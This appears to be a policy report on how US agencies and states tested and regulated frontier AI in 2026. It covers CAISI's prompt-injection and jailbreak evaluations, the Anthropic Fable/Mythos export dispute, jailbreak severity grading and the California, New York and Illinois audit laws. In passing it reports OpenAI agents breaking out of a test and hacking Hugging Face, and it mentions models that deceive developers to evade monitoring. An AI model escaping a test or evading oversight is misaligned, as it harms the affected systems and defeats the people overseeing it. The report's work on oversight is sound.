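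To test for hijacking, CAISI combined four harmful tasks with three places to hide the instructions: emails, calendar entries and documents. For each combination, it used practice cases to pick the most effective of 31 public attacks, then tried that attack on new cases. None of these attempts hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also ran an automated red team that adapts its attacks to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted it longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American models. The results contradict any blanket claim that Chinese models lack security. They also suggest that CAISI wasn't only trying to make Chinese AI look bad, since it could have left them out.

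CAISI acknowledges limits to the comparison. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers but accessed the American ones through the companies' services, with their filters switched on. Customers of Z.ai's own service might get different results. CAISI also didn't test versions of GLM-5.2 modified to remove refusals, and it calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The test had only 30 hacking requests, so one more answer changes the score by more than three percentage points.

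Six days later, NIST published the latest evaluation of a Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), produced jointly with the British institute. The assessment covers only hacking ability and does not measure how well Kimi K3 resists jailbreaks.

### Why American results stay private

These reports include some results on American models, because CAISI needs something to compare the Chinese models with. In the GLM-5.2 report, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% of the available points on a test of building exploits, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. CAISI had the filters around the American models switched off for this test. The findings that stay private mostly come from tests before release, including which weaknesses CAISI found and whether the company fixed them. OpenAI described some of this work in September 2025,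 but it chose what to include.

One practical reason for the difference is that CAISI needs no permission to test an open-weight model and publish the result, but needs the company's cooperation to test an unreleased American model. The company might stop cooperating if CAISI published embarrassing findings. Keeping the findings secret also gives the company time to fix weaknesses before attackers learn of them.

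That last argument doesn't explain the whole pattern. No one can fix the copies of DeepSeek that people have already downloaded, so attackers can keep using a published weakness in them indefinitely. If CAISI decided what to publish based on the danger to the public, it would probably be more careful about open-weight models than closed ones. The DeepSeek figures probably did little damage, because attackers already knew the technique behind them. But similar figures for a named American model, published after the weakness was fixed, would do no more damage and would be just as useful to a company choosing between products.

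In June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out Trump's new testing order, Executive Order 14409, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to the White House on 26 June asking it to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products and that open findings help other researchers.

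The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out the following month, so the pause was either short or didn't fully cover Chinese models. By November, however, the Associated Press was reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. The government completed its framework for voluntary testing in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Later in November, the House Homeland Security Committee warned that Chinese models can behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. CAISI is one of the few bodies equipped to look for such differences, but businesses that use these models can benefit from its work only if it shares its findings with them.

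## The June 2026 US testing order and the withdrawal of two Anthropic models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It created a voluntary scheme for testing the AI models that are best at hacking, and it ruled out using that scheme to license them. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, and Anthropic withdrew both worldwide. The department acted under export-control law, so it didn't strictly contradict the order, but companies now had good reason to wonder what would happen if they refused to join the testing scheme.

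### What section 3 of the order asks for

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several departments 60 days to build a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The EU publishes its compute threshold, but a developer learns the US threshold only if officials think it "appropriate" to share their assessment.

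The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model could help someone make a biological weapon or produce abusive images and still fall outside the order. The benchmark also measures what a model can do, not how well its safeguards work.

The other task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and officials can choose those partners together. For example, if a company plans to release a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could get access from 1 September. The order reportedly allowed 90 days until companies lobbied against it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed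 signals* (2026).

The order doesn't specify which tests officials should run in that time, what result would be worrying or what should happen if they find one. It also provides no new money, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

Under clause 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause doesn't stop officials from using powers that Congress gave them in other laws, which section 5 of the order expressly leaves intact.

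### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, before the voluntary framework existed. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations that use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had heavy filters against hacking requests. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking those filters before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

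Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, and their report reached the government. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, wouldn't confirm this to Congress in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, according to S&P Global (2026).

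Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic switched them off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. The order took effect immediately and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that many customers also reach a model through other software. A bank's coding tool, for example, might send requests from staff in London,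 Toronto and New York through a single account. The EU also lost Mythos, which it had been offered only days earlier after weeks of negotiation.

Restricting access by nationality was an odd response to a jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to sort its customers by nationality, the rule would have let an American criminal keep using the flaw and stopped a foreign engineer at Anthropic from using the model to fix it.

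### How serious was the flaw?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the government's side, claiming that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

Anthropic said the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had given it only spoken evidence. It called the jailbreak narrow. Its fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, and several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities.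 Every model it tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

If that comparison is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a lot to lose from a different result.

The government also has a better argument than the one Sacks made. Fable has all of Mythos's abilities behind its filters, so even a harmless breach could be a sign that more serious ones will follow. Anthropic replies that it deliberately set the filters to block many requests that are probably innocent, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. On this account, Amazon's researchers only got requests within that margin past the filters, which doesn't show that they could have done the same with dangerous ones. That is plausible, and testers could check it by trying the same technique on more dangerous tasks. Anthropic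 says the technique exposed none of Mythos's special abilities.

The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and the two were still in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. None of this proves that officials acted out of hostility, but the suspicion was hard to dispel because they had published no standard that anyone could use to check their decision.

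### How the government reversed it

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily. According to Fortune (2026), the officials said they would lift the restrictions once Anthropic had addressed the government's security concerns. A company would struggle to measure its progress against that condition.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5. The permission included foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he cited "significant progress" in the talks and Anthropic's promise to work with the government on unspecified "protocols and standards". Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5.

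The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The new filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did. Fable passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities, so the filter may have done more to end the dispute than to stop attackers.

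Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them. It said it would tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

### Was it an export at all?

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick used two legal powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence because military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might obtain a product. Freifeld, who saw the letter, reported for Reuters that Lutnick warned of this risk.

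Neither power fitted the case well. The department had long held that using software over the internet, without receiving its code, isn't an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests members thought the law didn't yet cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the military-intelligence rule applies only to a defined set of countries, while the order covered foreigners from every country. The department could reply that foreign users can copy a model's abilities by asking it vast numbers of questions and training a rival model on the answers. But under the department's own rules, merely potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it.

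Rozenshtein, by contrast, thought the legal basis was at least plausible, perhaps because some of a model's answers could count as controlled technology. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, a week before the department lifted it.

### No rule for verifying, grading or acting on a jailbreak

The government and others tested Fable before its release, but this didn't prevent the crisis. Nobody had agreed what to do if someone found a jailbreak after release.

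No rule required anyone to reproduce Amazon's result before Lutnick acted on it. Kessler told Congress that assessing models was the job of CAISI, the department's testing centre, which already had a voluntary testing agreement with Anthropic. He also said that an is-informed letter doesn't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. According to Anthropic, CAISI later tested the new safeguards and the old ones, which had supposedly failed, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That assessment might have changed the decision if CAISI had made it before the letter went out, but it might not have, since even strong safeguards can have a dangerous gap.

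On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions about the decision in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They requested the red-team reports behind the order and asked whether the department had tested other models by the same standard. They also asked whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the flaw, what would have to change for the department to lift the order, and who would decide. A published procedure would have answered most of these questions in advance. It might also have settled whether Anthropic refused to fix the flaw, which the two sides still dispute.

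Grading is just as unsettled. Anthropic acknowledged that the industry has no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, so governments have no agreed point at which to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale with four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already offer
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
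- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain it.

One jailbreak might be widely shared online and work on the first try, but provide only what free tools already do. Another might be secret and take weeks of skilled work, but let an expert break into many kinds of network. The public jailbreak would score high on the last two criteria, and the secret one on the first two. Anthropic's outline has no rule for combining the scores, so a company can't yet use it to decide which jailbreak to fix first.

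Even so, the scale would have helped in June. Sacks and Anthropic disagreed mainly about the first criterion, which testers can measure by giving the same tasks to weaker models. Anthropic did this and said on 12 June that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it published the model-by-model results only on the day the government lifted the order. An independent laboratory could have run the comparison within days of Amazon's report. Independence matters because developers write the scale and have an interest in low grades.

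Anthropic promised to start work at once on the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastating effect on power grids or banks, but it did not say what severity grade should lead a company or government to withdraw a model. It objected that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments", since every current safeguard has such weaknesses. That is probably right, but a government might reasonably act on a universal jailbreak before it had all the evidence. A good rule would therefore give officials emergency powers and require a quick review of how they used them.

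### The unpublished framework

The White House said the agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Three days later, White House staff went through the text with representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to a report in the Chinese financial press (Gao, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the companies that attended agreed to the arrangement.

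The public hasn't seen it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the meeting, who spoke to Nolan, Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) and Mitchell (*SCOOP*, 2026).

| Question | What the reports say | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national-security risk | What "state-of-the-art" and "national-security risk" mean |
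| Open-weight models? | Exempt for now, though officials are considering adding them | Whether a developer could submit one anyway |
| When? | Up to 30 days before release, on a version as close to final as possible | What happens after a bad result |
| Who reviews? | Officials from several agencies | Who has the final say |
| Under what security? | Secure storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' use | How far the developer's own staff can keep working with the model |
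| Who are the trusted partners? | Organisations that get the model early | How officials choose them, and whether foreign governments qualify |

Results from testing a nearly finished version apply to what customers will get. But testing this late leaves the company little time to fix problems, and it misses the chance to prevent dangers that arise while the company is still developing the model or using it internally. For example, the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July ran partly on an unreleased model.

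The order exempts open-weight models, so it does not cover the Chinese releases that worry US officials most. The exemption could help smaller American developers of open models, because they face fewer hurdles. But Nolan reports that some of them fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

In September, a coalition of groups from left and right called for the framework to be published, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The text was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed questions that outsiders could not answer, including whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. That question already mattered in practice because of the September dispute over British testers.

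The main public addition came at the end of September, when six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after meeting Trump, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The commitment has four points and focuses on independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes it as self-regulation, so it creates no legal duty.

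### A voluntary scheme or licensing in practice?

The testing order supports the mild reading because it rules out licensing and does not penalize developers that decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service describes the scheme as voluntary oversight that stops short of formal licensing, and worries that it may be too weak because developers could opt out. On this reading, the export order was a separate emergency measure against one company, and the department lifted it within three weeks.

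Some of the secrecy is sensible. A developer that had the benchmark could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a record of which attacks a model can carry out would interest hostile states. Mitchell reports that officials have also defended keeping the framework private by saying it is still changing.

These reasons justify much less secrecy than there is. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official conceded the difference but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Publishing the timetable, the criteria for trusted partners and the steps after a bad result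 would give an attacker almost no information.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case for the other reading. Its best evidence is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had requested it in place of the open launch the company had planned. No law required OpenAI to delay that launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

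In July a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward. He replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway. His reply is close to an official statement that the voluntary scheme has a penalty. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gao that a company can't really refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk. Critics outside the left also make this complaint, including Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who calls the scheme a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

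The second reading seems closer to the truth for developers of the most capable closed models, but not for open-weight developers and less advanced companies, which are outside the scheme. Calling the scheme "licensing" overstates the protection it gives developers in one respect. A company that applies for an ordinary export licence gets a review by several departments, but a developer that receives an is-informed letter may not. Its rivals also can't learn from the case which flaws to avoid.

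Such a system increases the risk of abuse, whoever is president. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but says officials could secretly favour a friendly company or make one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election. It wants Congress to require disclosure and give companies access to the courts. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

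Other changes wouldn't require Congress to act. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. These centres could also have checked Amazon's report. They don't depend on developers for money, and they already have secure facilities where they could examine the classified benchmark without making it public.

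## State laws in California, New York and Illinois, and bills in Congress

Federal testing is voluntary, but three states have passed binding laws that address testing. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028. All three laws require the largest developers to publish how they handle red-teaming and outside testing, and the state can fine a company that doesn't follow its own published plan. None requires a developer to red-team a model or let outsiders test it.

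### Which models and harms the laws cover

The three laws use almost the same definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later training. Most duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The laws cover only "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways:

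- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes hate speech, child abuse imagery, and fraud that ruins thousands of people one at a time. The wording on cyberattacks also seems to exclude attacks in which a human hacker uses a jailbroken model and directs each step. The Commerce Department cited roughly that danger when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. A company could therefore follow these laws without testing for such jailbreaks, although most leading developers do test for them.

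### California: publish a plan and keep to it

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, and asked a group of experts for a new approach. SB 53 followed their report, and an analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten subjects, several of which concern testing. The company must describe how it sets and checks thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it reviews the results before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and how it uses third parties to assess both the risks and the safeguards. The company chooses the thresholds, tests and pass marks itself. The law requires only a description of its approach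 to third parties, so a company could arguably comply by writing that it uses none. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

The company must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. It can include this report in its system card, the document that companies already publish with a new model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used no third-party evaluators would satisfy the last requirement by saying so. In the EU, by contrast, companies that have signed the Code of Practice must use outside evaluators unless they qualify for an exemption.

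Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what they removed and why. Readers can see from a marked redaction that something is missing. But the company writes the summary itself, so it can often leave out an unwelcome detail without redacting anything.

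The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it limits such omissions. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their framework. For example, a company that announced that outside experts had found no serious weakness, after those experts had reported one, would probably violate the ban. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt.

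Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For the smallest company classed as large, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU can fine the same company €15 million. SB 53 bans false statements by every frontier developer, but its penalty clause covers only large ones, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue could break the rule and face no penalty under the law.

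### Who checks that companies comply?

A Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Because companies have much of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, and public bodies then verify their claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later laws, since acting too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

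So far SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying their compliance. It gives no state body the power to test a model or inspect a developer's test records. California's Office of Emergency Services reviews reports of serious incidents and receives summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models that companies use internally. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law "merely provides disclosure of intent".

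Little public evidence exists on how well companies complied in the first year. The state's annual reports on safety incidents and on whistleblowers start only in January 2027. Both will be anonymised and aggregated, so they won't identify which companies had problems. The Carnegie report, published in November 2026, is mainly a guide to implementing the law. It treats some basic questions as open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. It also calls for California to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents.

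SB 53's reporting rule may be too narrow. Most of its definition of a "critical safety incident" depends on death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but the developer must report this only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. It was one of the most serious AI incidents of the year, but nobody was hurt, and it might not have met the conditions for the exception.

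The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A defender of SB 53 can argue on the same grounds that a stricter law would have been out of date by now. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but a weaker one against checking whether a company ran the tests it promised, since such checks would change with the company's framework.

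### New York: more detail and a dedicated office

New York's law copies much of SB 53, including the contents of the transparency report, the permitted redactions and the ban on misleading statements. But the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, so a one-line entry on outside testing would be harder to defend there than in California. It also requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one has happened, while California allows 15 days from discovery.

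The law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which large developers fund. From 1 January 2027, these developers must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts but not safety, so it works as a registration rather than a licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the law's main duties and $3 million for each later one.

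The office's power to make rules may matter more in the long run than the differences in wording. The office may consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, such as having companies send it their frameworks. It could presumably also ask for more information about tests without a new vote in the legislature. The law doesn't mention audits. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, supporters pushed for compulsory audits in both California and New York, but neither state kept the provision.

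### Illinois: an annual audit

The audit requirement survived in Illinois's SB 315, which passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds the three state laws very similar except for the audit, which no other state had required.

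The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large if that is later. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier-model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result.

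The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the Act on frameworks and transparency. That section requires the developer to publish a framework, follow it, publish transparency reports and not make misleading statements. The audit doesn't cover the separate section on incident reporting. The auditor also has to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework.

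Developers must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what they have published. They can require the auditor to read these on company premises and restrict note-taking. The Act doesn't specify whether the auditor may test the model. An auditor might argue that it needs to repeat a few tests to check the published results, and the developer might reply that its records are enough.

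The auditor's report must describe any material deviation from the requirements, the reasons for it, the audit method, the information the auditor saw and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a copy that the developer itself has redacted. The state agency and the attorney general also receive a redacted copy, and the Act lets the developer apply its permitted redactions even if they ask for access. Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public-records requests, so the legislature evidently expected officials to obtain some. If officials see only the redacted copy, they will struggle to judge whether the developer was justified in removing a failed test.

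| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Required now | Required from January 2027, "in detail" | Required from January 2028 |
| Outside testing of models | Company describes its approach | Company describes its approach in detail | Company describes its approach |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
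| Maximum penalty under the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

### How a weak framework passes an audit

Suppose a developer, Alder, releases a model with extensive knowledge of viruses. Alder's framework commits it to running a public multiple-choice biology test and treating the model as dangerous if it scores above 95%. Alder will test the safeguards or bring in outsiders only if the model exceeds that score. The model scores 91%, so Alder does no further testing. Alder publishes the score and states that no third party was involved.

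Birch promises in its framework to have outside virologists attack every new model for four weeks, and not to release a model if their jailbreaks work on more than 5% of harmful requests. But Birch has brought its launch forward, so the virologists get only three weeks, in which their jailbreaks work on 3% of harmful requests.

Alder passes its audit because it did everything it had promised. Birch's auditor has to report the missing week if it counts as a material deviation, and the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million because Birch didn't follow its framework. Yet Birch's customers have good evidence that its safeguards work, while nobody has tried to jailbreak Alder's model.

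This kind of audit therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. Birch's lawyers might advise it to replace "four weeks" with "an appropriate period". The law only partly counters this. Frameworks are public, so a critic can point out that Alder's 95% threshold is absurd, and if Birch materially weakened its framework, it would have to publish its reasons. If Alder claimed that its model was safe from biological misuse, the claim might count as a misleading statement. But an auditor cannot reject Alder's threshold, even if they think it is far too high.

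The audit makes it harder than under SB 53 alone for a company with an impressive framework to skip half the tests unnoticed. To deal with Alder as well, a legislature would have to set some minimum standard for the framework, as the EU's Code does by calling for state-of-the-art methods.

### Who should be allowed to audit?

Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) wrote in a Chicago Tribune column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, that the law "describes a profession that does not exist". Illinois requires audits consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards", a term from financial accounting. Accountants have had decades to agree on their standards, but frontier AI auditors have no comparable rules, and the state doesn't license or approve them.

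Payment is the most obvious problem. The ban on fees that depend on results removes the crudest form of pressure, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a more forgiving one next year. Only a handful of companies are large and advanced enough to need these audits. An accounting firm can usually afford to lose a client, but an AI auditor with three clients would lose about a third of its business if one left. Illinois doesn't limit how many years in a row a company can use the same auditor, and it doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether an auditor that also sells the developer consulting services would qualify.

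Investors find financial audits useful even though companies choose and pay their auditors, but shareholders have their own reasons to want accurate accounts. The people most at risk from a badly tested model may have no connection with the company that developed it. Illinois already calculates and charges each large developer's share of the cost of administering the Act. It could collect audit fees the same way and choose the auditors itself. This would require a new law and state staff who could tell a good auditor from a bad one.

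Safety researchers move between developers, evaluators, universities and government, and many hope to move again, which creates a less visible conflict of interest. An auditor who might apply for a job at the audited company next year has a reason to soften criticism, and the Illinois ban on financial interests doesn't clearly cover the prospect of a job. The Carnegie report lists a writer who now works for the California office that administers SB 53, another who has gone to Anthropic and an adviser who has gone to OpenAI. These moves don't show that anyone's judgement was affected, but they illustrate how small the field is.

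Shared beliefs are harder to regulate. If everyone on an audit team thinks loss of control over AI is the main danger, the team may examine that part of a framework closely and skim the part on weapons. A team that thinks the danger is exaggerated may do the opposite. Auditors drawn from the same circles as the developer's safety staff may not question assumptions the two groups share. Excluding people for their views would be wrong and remove much of the available expertise. Mixed teams seem a better remedy, along with published methods that let outsiders see what the auditors chose to examine.

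The shortage of experts makes all these problems worse, since each exclusion shrinks an already small pool. MultiState estimated that Illinois had allowed about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise, but the demand may come sooner. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Companies that hire auditors within a few weeks will probably choose evaluators they already know.

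### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues (January 2026), contains the most developed plan for dealing with this. Some of its authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could win auditing contracts, so they have an interest in the idea. The paper's proposals on independence would still constrain such organisations quite tightly. Auditors would have to disclose all financial relationships with developers, and people moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, would face a waiting period. The authors also propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they examine.

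To ensure quality, they propose an accreditation programme with different tiers and specialities, so that a firm could qualify to audit cybersecurity but not biological risk. Several specialist firms could share one audit. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would oversee the firms, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It could take away a bad auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Illinois has no equivalent, so for now a developer largely decides whether its auditor is competent.

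The paper's other main idea is that an audit should state how much confidence readers can place in it. It defines four AI Assurance Levels:

- **AAL-1** matches the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. The authors recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** involves more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a look at the company as a whole. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
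- **AAL-3** takes still fewer of the company's claims for granted. The authors don't think it is technically or organisationally feasible yet.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out any significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

If a company claims that its safeguards blocked 97% of jailbreaks, an auditor relying mostly on the company might read its test report and check the calculation. An auditor with deeper access might examine the original logs, interview the testers and ask whether anyone had discarded a worse result. To rule out deception, the auditor would also need to know that the logs were complete and that customers got the same model that was tested, which is much harder to prove.

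Illinois doesn't specify an assurance level. Its access clause would allow an audit close to AAL-2, but an auditor could also read "reasonably necessary" narrowly and review only the paperwork. The public would have trouble telling the two audits apart, since both reports would find that the developer had substantially complied. Requiring each report to state its assurance level would fix this with almost no extra work and without revealing anything that could help an attacker.

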